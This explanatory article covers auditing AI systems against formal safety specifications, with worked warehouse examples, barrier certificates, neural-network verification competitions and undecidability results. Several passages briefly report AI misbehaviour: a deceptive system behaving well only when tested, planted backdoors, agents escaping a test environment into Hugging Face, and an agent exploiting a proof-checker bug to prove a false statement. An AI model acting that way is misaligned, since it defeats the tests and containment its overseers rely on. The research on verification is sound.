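# Auditing AI Systems Against Formal Safety Specifications: What a Model of the World Can and Cannot Verify

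## What does it mean to audit an AI system against a formal safety rule?

A formal safety audit checks whether an AI system obeys a safety rule. The rule is a mathematical statement, and the check uses a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. This is a form of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits instead of sampling their behaviour. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use such proofs. A well-known success is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the rest of a computer) that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification.

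*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains why AI systems are harder to verify than ordinary software. A proof about ordinary software relies on a fixed machine whose designer knows what each instruction does, but a delivery robot acts in surroundings that its designer only partly knows. Someone must first describe how those surroundings respond, and the proof is then about that description.

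### The parts of an audit

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) states the problem in the form that most later work follows. The inputs are a model S of the system, a model E of its environment and a property Φ, and the output is yes or no, depending on whether S satisfies Φ in E. A no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property, and a yes sometimes comes with a proof that others can check. Wing writes the same question as E, M ⊨ P, where M is the system, P is the property and ⊨ means "satisfies".

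*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) arranged these parts into a scheme of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and built a research agenda for advanced AI around it. Its authors do not claim that the scheme is new, and trace it to a problem-solving program that Newell and Simon published in 1961.

A toy example illustrates each part. At every step, a warehouse vehicle is in one of three states: clear of people, near a person, or in a collision. The table gives the probability of each next state.

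| Current state | Next: clear | Next: near | Next: collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| near | 0.999 | 0 | 0.001 |
| collision | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row means only that a collision ends the run. The rule is that a run starting in the clear state must have at most a 1% chance of a collision within 100 steps.

The table is a *world-state model* ("the model" for short), a mathematical description of the states the world can be in and how the system's actions move it from one to the next. The table doesn't list actions because the vehicle's control program is fixed, so the numbers already reflect its choices. For a program that brakes earlier near people, the 0.001 entry might well be smaller. A person wrote the numbers in this table, whereas a *learned world model* is trained on data and is often a neural network that predicts the next state or observation.

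The rule is a *formal safety specification*. It uses a *state predicate*, a yes-or-no property of a single state, which here is "collision". Its *horizon*, the number of steps the rule covers, is 100. Any run of 100 steps either contains a collision or does not, so classifying a run requires no interpretation. The 1% limit applies to the total probability of the runs that contain a collision.

The *verifier* is the procedure that decides whether the system follows the rule in the model, or bounds the probability that it does. A verifier is *sound* if it never passes a system that breaks the rule in the model. A sound verifier may still reject a system that follows the rule, or fail to reach a decision. Even a verifier that rejected every system would be sound, though it would be useless.

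An auditor would like to receive a *certificate* along with the verdict. A certificate is a finite piece of evidence that someone else can check without repeating the search that found it. The search may take enormous effort or a clever AI system that nobody trusts, but checking the certificate need not require either. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so people can rely on the proof by understanding only the checker.

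The paper's appendix defines the scheme formally. A policy π, representing the AI system, takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system passes if that number lies in a permissible set. For the warehouse, ψ(π, m) can be the probability of 100 steps without a collision, with a permissible set from 0.99 to 1.

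Because m returns a set of distributions instead of just one, the modeller can admit ignorance. If nobody knows how often people step in front of the vehicle, the modeller can leave that open, without assigning it a probability, and require the rule to hold for every possibility. This is called *nondeterminism*. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it for human behaviour in particular, since an accurate and readable model of a human being would be hard to build.

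### Rules about outputs and rules about outcomes

If a rule only relates an AI system's inputs to its outputs, a verifier can check it from the system alone, without a model of the world. A rule that relates inputs to outcomes does need such a model, because what follows from an output depends on things outside the system. Researchers have tried both kinds of rule on the same aircraft design.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes in the distance, direction and speed of an intruding aircraft, and returns one of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" (do nothing) to a strong turn left or right. The advisories were originally stored in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks.

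*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for such networks and used it to check rules about their outputs. One rule was that, under stated conditions, the network must never answer "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. The solver searched each of the 42 networks tested for an input that would violate the rule and established that none existed. The check uses the network's weights and a region of possible inputs, but no model of how aircraft fly.

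"No near mid-air collision" is a rule about outcomes, so it cannot be checked from the network's weights alone. Whether an advisory prevents a collision also depends on how the aircraft turns, what the intruder does and which advisories follow. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore added a model of motion. Its assumptions favored the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys each advisory instantly and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a near collision as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation with no vertical separation. They then worked backwards from every such situation, looking for a path to it from a starting point outside the system's range of 60,760 feet.

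They found many, usually the first within a minute, and confirmed them by replaying them on the original networks. In one, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turns it back in. So networks of this design can satisfy sensible-looking rules about their outputs and still fly an aircraft into a collision, even in a model whose assumptions favor them. These were early prototypes, so the result doesn't establish whether any certified product is safe. But it shows why proofs about outputs, though much easier to get, are a poor substitute for proofs of the rule people care about.

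### What the audit adds to testing

Testing and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to expose its failures) can show that a system is unsafe, but they do not by themselves bound the failures that remain. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) traces this to the logic of the safety claim. A program is safe if no input, run for any number of steps, produces a violation. A passed test covers only one input, while a proof covers all of them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes a similar case for the computing infrastructure around AI systems, where a proof can eliminate a whole class of vulnerabilities but a patch removes only one.

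The aircraft study put a number on the difference. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the assumptions of their formal check, a hundred batches for each type of encounter. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch found about 17 collisions on average. With the vertical separation changing, it found 0.07, or roughly seven collisions in 150 million encounters. The fastest own aircraft in any of those seven or so flew at 343 feet per second, while the formal check turned up a collision at 964. The method could also return good news, which no number of simulations can do with certainty. For own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, it proved the absence of collisions in about 32 minutes. (The proof holds for a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid. The unrounded networks would need a further argument.)

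Dalrymple and colleagues claim that tests alone cannot be enough for safety-critical AI. Red-teamers may miss a serious failure. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, but users got around its precautions within a day. A developer could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect, and a deceptive system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

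This objection seems right about red-teaming as a source of guarantees, but it is too strong as a general statement about random testing. The paper itself accepts that a million miles of driving without an intervention is evidence about the failure rate, as long as conditions stay the same. Testing would work rather well for the warehouse rule. If the vehicle completes 299 independent runs of 100 steps without a collision, that supports the 1% limit at 95% confidence, provided the runs are a fair sample of normal operation. A limit of one in a million would require about three million collision-free runs. Testing becomes impractical as the tolerated failure rate falls, and misleading when deployment differs from the test or an adversary picks the inputs.

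A model-based audit also depends on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and they note that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can dispute a written assumption. The disadvantage is that the audit relies on somebody's description of the warehouse floor, while a physical test uses the floor itself.

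### The condition on every result

Every positive result therefore proves only that, if the world behaves as the model describes, the system follows the rule with at least the stated probability. The audit doesn't establish whether the world behaves that way.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which concerns binding commitments for AI agents, writes the missing step as a formula: ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⟹ Safe(w). Here w is the world and s is the state as the system records it. ρ(w, s) means that the record corresponds to the world, and C(s) means that the record complies with the contract. For an agent with a spending limit, a proof can show that the reservations in its ledger never exceed the budget, which is C. To conclude that actual spending stays within the budget, we also need to know that it never exceeds the recorded reservations, which is ρ. If the agent can pay without making a reservation,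 it can overspend even though the proof about the ledger is correct.

*Model error* is the distance between the next-state probabilities the model predicts and the actual ones. If people approach the vehicle with probability 0.12 per step, the "clear" row of the table is off by 0.02. A *runtime monitor* can help detect such error by comparing observations with the model's assumptions during operation, and it triggers a fallback when they disagree. Seshia and colleagues proposed designing systems around assumptions that a monitor can check efficiently. An auditor can also fix a *context of use*, which states the question and operating conditions for which the model's results count as evidence. If the context covers only the day shift, the results don't count as evidence about the night shift.

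The inference from a passed audit to a safe system can break at the rule, at the model or at the check. (Kang and Kim count four places, because they separate the program that checks a proof from the consistency of the mathematics behind it.)

A rule can fail to express what people meant by it. The warehouse rule counts only collisions, so a vehicle that parks across a fire exit still complies. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) presents a system that provably preserves every rule its users declare, but notes that if a rule is badly specified, the system will enforce it and misbehave in the real application. Wing adds that some properties people want, such as ethical conduct, may be impossible to formalise, and a property that can't be formalised can't be formally verified.

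The model can be wrong, and a good record of prediction does not rule this out. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone. In the warehouse example, a model that set the chance of moving from "near" to "collision" to zero would mispredict only one near state in a thousand, yet under that model the vehicle would pass any limit on collisions. Kang and Kim describe a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The people who validated the environment had treated its package registry as a channel for downloading software, but the registry could also be made to send requests to other servers. Nobody had proved the environment safe, but a proof based on their view of the registry would have been valid, and the agents would still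 have escaped. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025)* lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and describes them as still challenging to construct.

Errors in the check are the easiest of these to address. *Reluplex* used floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that its safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee soundness. Kang and Kim report that a 2026 release of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed a soundness bug found with the help of an OpenAI model. They also report that a later release that year fixed three more, and that an OpenAI agent had used one of these to write two separate proofs of a false statement. To catch such bugs, an auditor can run the certificate through a second, independently written checker, but this won't reveal an error in the warehouse table, such as a 0.1 that should have been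 0.12.

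## How is a rule checked against a model?

The warehouse rule allows at most a 1% chance of a collision within 100 steps. Listing every run and adding up the probabilities of those with a collision is impractical, because even this three-state model has nearly 10²¹ different collision-free runs of 100 steps. The method used instead depends on whether the model is a finite table, a set of equations of motion, a simulator, or a loop with a neural network inside it.

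### Counting backwards through the steps

Probabilistic model checking works on models with a finite number of states. Write p(k, s) for the chance of a collision within k steps when the vehicle is now in state s. With no steps left, this chance is 1 in the collision state and 0 elsewhere. For every extra step, the verifier averages the previous values over the possible next states, using the probabilities in the model:

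p(k, clear) = 0.9 · p(k − 1, clear) + 0.1 · p(k − 1, near)

p(k, near) = 0.999 · p(k − 1, clear) + 0.001

The last term is the 0.001 chance of moving straight from "near" to "collision", where p is always 1. Repeating the calculation gives these values.

| Steps left | Chance of collision from clear | Chance of collision from near |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.100% |
| 2 | 0.010% | 0.100% |
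| 3 | 0.019% | 0.110% |
| 100 | 0.897% | 0.987% |

A run starts in the clear state, so the answer is about 0.90% and the rule passes. A rough count gives about the same result, since the vehicle spends about one step in eleven near a person, or about 9.0 steps out of 100, and each of those steps carries a 0.001 chance of a collision. The margin is thin, because the same vehicle would break the 1% limit with a horizon of 112 steps. With no horizon, its chance of a collision would be 1.

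A nondeterministic model leaves some choices open, such as whether a worker stays put or walks towards the vehicle. At each of these points in the recursion, the verifier computes the average for each option and keeps the largest. The final number is an upper bound on the chance of a collision, whatever the worker does.

The arithmetic is easy, and the trouble is the number of states. Ten people who can each stand on any of 100 floor squares already give 10²⁰ combinations. Verification researchers call this the state explosion problem, and much of their work consists of merging states that make no difference to the rule. (For some richer models the problem is worse than size, because no algorithm can decide the rule at all.)

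### Certificates for continuous motion

A vehicle's position and speed vary continuously, so no table can list all its states. For models with continuous states, engineers look for a *barrier function*, a formula B that assigns a number to every state. B must be at most zero in every starting state and above zero in every bad state, and it must never rise during a run. B then stays at or below zero throughout every run, so no run enters a bad state.

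Suppose the vehicle is braking hard in front of a wall. Its speed is v m/s, the wall is d metres away, and it decelerates at a constant rate of a m/s². Let B = v²/(2a) − d, the stopping distance minus the remaining distance. While the vehicle brakes, both distances shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. If the vehicle hit the wall, d would be 0 while v was still positive, so B would be positive. A vehicle that starts with B = −1 therefore stops a metre short. The same argument shows, without computing a trajectory, that the vehicle does not hit the wall from any speed and distance for which B starts at or below zero.

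If the model contains chance, a bad state may be reachable with some small probability, and the function has to bound that probability. A function V does this if it is never negative, is at least 1 on bad states, and, from any other state, has an expected value at the next step no greater than its current value. The probability of ever reaching a bad state from a starting state x₀ is then at most V(x₀).

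We can see why by stopping each run as soon as it enters a bad state. The average of V over all runs starts at V(x₀) and never increases. At any later time, V is at least 1 for each run that has stopped in a bad state and at least 0 for every other run. So the fraction of bad runs cannot exceed the average, which cannot exceed V(x₀). This result is called Ville's inequality.

The warehouse needs a slightly looser version because a vehicle that runs forever is certain to collide, which would force V(clear) to be 1. For a finite horizon of n steps, V may rise in expectation by up to a constant c per step, and the bound becomes V(x₀) + c·n. Here V is 0 in the clear state, 0.00091 near a person and 1 in a collision, and c is 0.000091.

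- From clear, the expected next value is 0.1 × 0.00091 = 0.000091, a rise of exactly c.
- From near, it is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, which is below the allowed 0.00091 + 0.000091 = 0.001001.

The chance of a collision within 100 steps is therefore at most 100 × 0.000091, or 0.91%. This bound is slightly above the exact probability of 0.897%, but it is still low enough to pass the rule. Anyone can check the certificate with a calculator.

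With continuous states, the inequalities must hold at infinitely many points. Engineers can restrict the search to polynomials, for which optimisation software can sometimes prove an inequality everywhere. They can also train a neural network as the function and verify it afterwards. Relying on the network without verifying it is risky. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) tested a learned barrier function meant to override a robot's controller whenever an action looked unsafe, but only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe. They attribute this to the usual training method, which enforces the conditions only at sampled states.

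Neural certificates that come with a verification problem are still small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The networks include the motion model and the controller, and have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. For each network, a tool must show that the certificate's conditions hold throughout the bounded state space, which is a much stronger requirement than good behaviour near a few sample points.

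### Simulating the model

Statistical model checking gives up on covering every run. The verifier simulates the model n times, counts the runs that break the rule, and reports the fraction with a margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs for an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.001 at 95% confidence, the formula gives ln(40)/0.000002, or about 1.84 million runs. This number doesn't depend on the number of states, so the method suits simulators far too large for the backward recursion. However, making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs.

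For the warehouse, 1.84 million runs might not settle the question. The auditor can pass the vehicle only if the measured fraction is at most 0.9%, to leave room for the error of 0.1 percentage points. The true value in the model is 0.897%, and chance alone would push the measured fraction over 0.9% about one time in three. The simpler test of 299 collision-free runs fares worse, because this vehicle would fail it about 93% of the time even though it keeps the rule. The recursion got the exact answer with about 300 multiplications. (Hoeffding's bound is also wasteful here, as it takes no account of how rare collisions are. Sharper statistical methods reach the same margin with tens of thousands of runs.)

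Rarer failures are even harder to rule out by simulation. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft. Showing with 95% confidence, by simulation alone, that a system meets this target would take about three billion simulated hours without a failure. Nath and colleagues ran a million simulations of a small quadcopter flying past an obstacle and found seven collisions. They then computed a region guaranteed to contain every position the quadcopter could reach, and it overlapped the obstacle. The overlap shows only that the safety proof fails, because such a region is normally larger than the set of positions the quadcopter can actually reach and may touch an obstacle that no trajectory hits. Nath and colleagues present the overlap as immediate proof that a collision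 is possible, but the evidence for that is the seven simulated collisions.

All these runs happen inside the model. He et al. define the true failure rate as an average over the scenarios that the real system and its surroundings produce, whereas a simulator draws its scenarios from estimates of both. More runs reduce the sampling error but not the error in those estimates.

He and colleagues conclude that researchers should prove that a complex robot's overall failure rate is below a stated threshold, rather than keep trying to prove the robot safe in every scenario. That is a sensible target for a system like a self-driving car, since nobody expects a proof that it will never crash. But a proof about the real failure rate would still need a bound on the simulator's error. Their approach also needs a way to handle things that have no natural probability, such as a person trying to defeat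 the safety measures. For these they propose assuming reasonable worst cases, which brings back the nondeterminism of the backward recursion.

### Neural networks inside the loop

When the controller is a neural network and the states are continuous, the verifier has to work out what the network can output over a whole region of inputs.

Suppose a tiny network has one input x, which lies between 0 and 2, and the output y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1). The function relu, a standard building block of neural networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The crudest method bounds the two terms separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y must lie between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because the true range is 0 to 1. The method treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x.

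*Linear bound propagation* keeps this dependence by enclosing each relu between straight lines. In this region relu(x) is just x, and relu(x − 1) lies between x − 1 and x/2. Subtracting puts the output between x/2 and 1, which gives the true range of 0 to 1. In larger networks, these bounds are also wider than the true range. The verifier then splits the region into pieces, or treats "this relu is on" and "this relu is off" as separate cases, and computes bounds for each piece or case. Ladner and colleagues report that tools combining linear bounds with this kind of splitting on graphics processors again performed best in 2026.

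To check a rule about outcomes, the verifier alternates between the network and the model. It starts from a box of possible states, bounds the network's commands over that box, applies the equations of motion, and encloses the result in a new box. If no box up to the time horizon contains a bad state, the system satisfies the rule in the model. Each new box includes some states that cannot occur, and the next step starts from that box, so the excess can grow quickly.

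The ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which *Reluplex* made famous in 2017, show progress on the first half of this problem. Each network has 300 neurons. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 neural network verification competition uses 186 checks on these networks and allows 116 seconds for each. The competition had eight teams in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven in 2026.

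The largest network in the 2026 contest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the organisers' choice to include it doesn't mean that a tool solved every check on it. Some of the checks change a single pixel. The contest's vision transformers, relatives of the networks behind language models, have only two or three layers, and the rule lets each pixel value change by at most 1/255 of its range. The best tools can fail even on networks trained to make proofs easier. In a trial of 60,000 checks on six such classifiers, the leading tool failed to finish 2,994 within 1,000 seconds each.

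One benchmark in the contest concerns chatbots. A small network with 128 hidden neurons must recognise a question, such as whether the user is talking to a robot, even after rewording. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings, and a language model turns the sentences into points in a 30-dimensional space. The verifier checks every point in a box that encloses the rewordings, but the proof doesn't cover the language model.

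The networks checked are much smaller when they control a system in a feedback loop. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition on 12 such problems with up to 12 state variables. In one problem, a tool called CORA took about three seconds to prove that a car's cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down. Across 23 variants of the 12 problems, CORA verified 14, found violations in seven and left two undecided. One of the 14 proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, covers only a reduced range of starting states. One undecided case was a spacecraft-docking controller with two layers of 256 neurons. Its simulated runs looked stable, but the computed region of reachable states grew too fast to be useful.

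An aircraft problem in the same competition shows why open choices matter. The pilot can respond to each advisory to climb or descend with any of several accelerations. CORA could not handle all of them together, so its developers tested two fixed strategies. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, the system passes if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but fails if the pilot picks the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. Simulations with a typical pilot would have missed the failure. Even a pass with the second strategy would not prove that the system passes for every pilot, because the worst choice in each second may not be the worst over ten seconds.

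How the developer trains the network also affects how long the check takes. In a navigation problem, CORA checked two controllers of the same size against the same rule. It took 412 seconds for the one with standard training and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. A developer who wants a proof would benefit from planning for it before training.

The image contest can include a network with 138 million parameters because an image check passes one small region through the network once. A loop is hard to check even with 512 neurons because it feeds the output back in, perhaps a hundred times, and the excess from each pass compounds. Nath and colleagues put the practical limit for neural controllers in a loop at a few hundred neurons. The motion planners they are interested in, which produce a robot's path from images or spoken instructions, often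 have millions of parameters.

One solution is to leave the planner unverified. The planner generates a path, which is held fixed, and a small second network is trained to follow it. The verifier checks only the second network and the motion model. A tracking network with two layers of eight neurons steered a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables past an obstacle for 100 steps of 0.05 seconds. The proof covered a whole region of starting points and took about 36 minutes to compute. In operation, the robot follows the path in a library of verified paths that is closest to the planner's latest suggestion. With a vision-language model as the planner on a simpler vehicle, following its raw suggestions was safe in only 16% of 50 trials. Using the verified library raised this to 100% for the same starting region.

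This may be the most promising pattern for large AI systems, since the proof doesn't have to cover the large network. But it works because the tracking network can ignore a bad suggestion, and because "stay out of this sphere" is a rule about positions, which the motion model includes. If obstacles move after the check, someone has to check the paths again.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Sasaki and colleagues note that neural network verification is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. Each relu is either on or off, so a network with 300 undecided relus has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. For one benchmark in the 2026 contest, the designer translated logic puzzles with up to 100 yes-or-no variables into neural networks, so that an input violating the rule exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A tool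 that could quickly verify every network of this type could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, which no known method can do.

Checking an answer is much easier than finding one. If the answer is a violation, the checker runs the network once on the offending input. If the answer is a proof, the checker confirms the bound on each piece of the region that the search split up. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. The comparison somewhat understates the work of checking a proof. A single input is always enough to show a violation, but a proof that none exists may have an enormous number of pieces, and the checker must go through all of them, even though each check takes little computation.

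Most current tools don't supply such proofs. The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so a false report that a rule holds goes unnoticed unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the main set of benchmarks, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample, 58 from another tool and one from the winner. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no counted errors and reported 1,947 times that a rule holds, yet its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the code from their prompts. If each result came with a checkable proof, it would hardly matter how the code was written. The organisers name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

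Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee they give, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests: improvised, then standardised, then randomly generated from templates |
| 4–5 | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses, and at level 5 also to its internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever, at level 7 starting where problems seem likeliest |
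| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. The backward recursion and the barrier functions belong at level 9, and the warehouse certificate, with its two lines of arithmetic, reaches level 10. Statistical checking doesn't fit the scale as well, but it seems closest to level 8 because Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error after a finite number of runs. The scale applies only to the verifier, so a proof about a poor model can still reach level 10.

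Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems will take over finding proofs. They describe training an AI agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can do nothing except add proven statements to a library. It would learn mathematics and computer science but little about people, which they expect to limit its opportunities to cause harm. Such an agent could make level-9 guarantees far easier to produce, but the guarantees still wouldn't cover the parts of a system that the theorem leaves out.

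### Where verified software still fails

Those parts are where verified software has failed in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers have to keep their data consistent while messages get lost and machines crash. The developers of all three had proved that their designs handle this correctly.

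Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers and others returned wrong results to users. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proven part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. The proofs assumed, for example, that the connecting layer passes messages on correctly, but it did not always do so.

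A proof about a neural controller can also depend on code outside the network. In one problem that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a separate step subtracts 10 from the network's output to produce the motor command. The proof assumes this step, so it doesn't apply to deployed software that leaves it out. In response to their own findings, Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

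## Which rules cannot be checked even when the model is exact?

For some safety questions, no method always finds the answer, even when the model is exact, the verifier has no bugs, and the computer is as fast as you like. Ordinary programs show this most clearly because a programming language defines exactly what every instruction does, so the failure can't come from an error in the model.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper that decides which programs from an AI assistant may run. The gatekeeper is given the rule, can read the code and has no time limit. The programs may use unlimited time and memory.

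### Three kinds of rule

The gatekeeper might enforce a "never" rule (such as never opening a safe), an "eventually" rule (such as answering every customer at some point), or a rule that compares two runs. An example of a comparison rule is that a published report must not depend on a secret, which requires the program to publish the same report whichever value the secret has.

Pérez-Acle asks which verdicts can always come with a certificate. Here, a method *confirms* a verdict if it eventually finds a certificate for every program to which the verdict applies, and never finds one for any other program. It may search forever on those other programs.

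| Rule | Can a method confirm every violation? | Can a method confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |
| Publish the same report for both secrets | No | No |

A "no" means that no single method works for every program. Many individual programs are still easy to check. For example, a program that contains no instruction for opening the safe clearly never opens it.

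The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If a program stops, we can confirm this by running it. But no method can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. If one could, we could run it alongside the program until either the program stopped or the method confirmed that it never would, which would solve the halting problem.

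Now take any program M and build a new one around it, which runs M without any visible action and opens the safe if M stops. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever. A method that confirmed every safe program would therefore confirm every program that runs forever, which is impossible. (Pérez-Acle takes this construction from earlier work on containing superintelligent AI. The classification of all three rules on both sides is the newer part.)

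For some programs of this type, nobody knows whether the safe will ever open. One such program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, is that no such number exists. The safe will therefore stay closed forever if and only if the conjecture is true. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so a practical test won't catch a violation. Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps and the safe stayed closed. A control program, built on the false claim that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

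Even violations of the "eventually" rule cannot always be confirmed. A program that runs M and answers its customers only if M stops will break the rule exactly when M runs forever. Compliance is no easier to confirm. If a program runs M for n steps when customer n arrives, and refuses to answer if M has stopped by then, every customer gets an answer exactly when M runs forever.

A similar construction works for the secret. If the secret is 0, the program publishes a 0 at once. If the secret is 1, it runs M first and publishes a 0 only if M stops. When M runs forever, the first report contains a 0 and the second stays empty, so the secret leaks. But someone watching the runs can never tell whether the second report will stay empty or is just slow. This result depends on the rule counting a missing entry as a difference. If the rule counted only contradictory entries, such as a 0 in one report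 where the other has a 1, watching both runs would catch every violation. It would still be impossible to confirm compliance in general, because a program could run M and then publish the secret.

Pérez-Acle also proves a general test for when a method can confirm a verdict about a program's visible behaviour. It can do so exactly when every program that deserves the verdict produces some finite record of events that settles it, whatever the program does later. He therefore advises people who write rules to require something that a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. This advice is sensible for record-keeping, but it helps less with the rules that matter most for dangerous systems, because no rewording can turn "never release a pathogen" into an event one can wait for.

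### Random programs and hostile ones

Because of this theorem, every sound verifier fails to certify some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one for any sound verifier. The program searches for the verifier's certificate of the program's own safety, and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound verifier can't certify this program, so the search never succeeds and the safe stays closed. The program is only slightly longer than the verifier. For four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters, the construction added fewer than 950 characters. (His version for the "eventually" rule needs a repair, because the program as described searches forever and so never answers anyone. Checking only the first n certificates for customer n fixes it.)

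We lose nothing by refusing that program, since it does nothing useful. How often ordinary programs cause trouble matters more in practice. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and tested whether each opened the safe within a fixed number of steps. About 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2%. A test of 32 steps missed at most 0.2% at any program length, and a test of 128 steps missed none.

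The comparison of two reports, by contrast, wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs at each length, however long the test ran. In the cases Pérez-Acle examined, both runs published the same endless sequence at different speeds, so one report was always ahead of the other when the test stopped.

He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". That seems right for these programs, but the evidence is narrower than one would expect from the number 2.2 million. He excluded programs whose true status none of his methods could settle, which are where the obstruction would appear. Random strings of instructions also don't resemble the code an AI assistant writes. Anyone who wants a harmful program to pass a fixed-length test can add a countdown. In one of his templates, a counter set to d delays the forbidden operation until step 2d + 3, so if the counter is set to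 a million, a test of two million steps ends before the operation runs. A verifier that analyzes the code can still find the forbidden operation behind a countdown this simple.

### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims a different limit. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the full list can print them. Hasan encodes one decision of an AI system as a string x containing the input, the output and the rule, and writes P(x) for "the output obeys the rule". He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions once their complexity exceeds some threshold.

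His theorem instead shows that, for large enough n, no sound proof system can prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". If one could, a short program could search through its proofs until it found one of a statement in this form, then print the x in it. That program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log n bits to write down n. For large n, x would therefore have a description shorter than n bits, contradicting K(x) > n.

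The argument is valid, but it is Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem with the condition P(x) added. The unprovable part is that x is complex. The argument does not rule out proving P(x) alone, which is all an auditor needs. For example, a log of a million random speeds below 2 m/s is highly complex, but a simple program can read it once and confirm that every speed is below the limit. A computer can also check Hasan's own examples, such as a minimum stopping distance, case by case.

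Complexity is the wrong measure of how hard a program is to certify. The Goldbach program has very low complexity, since it fits in a few lines, but nobody can currently certify it.

Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance. That is a good idea, but the theorem doesn't support it. An attached proof must still be a proof in some fixed system, so if compliant decisions really became unprovable above a threshold, there would be no proofs to attach.

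### What makes a rule checkable again

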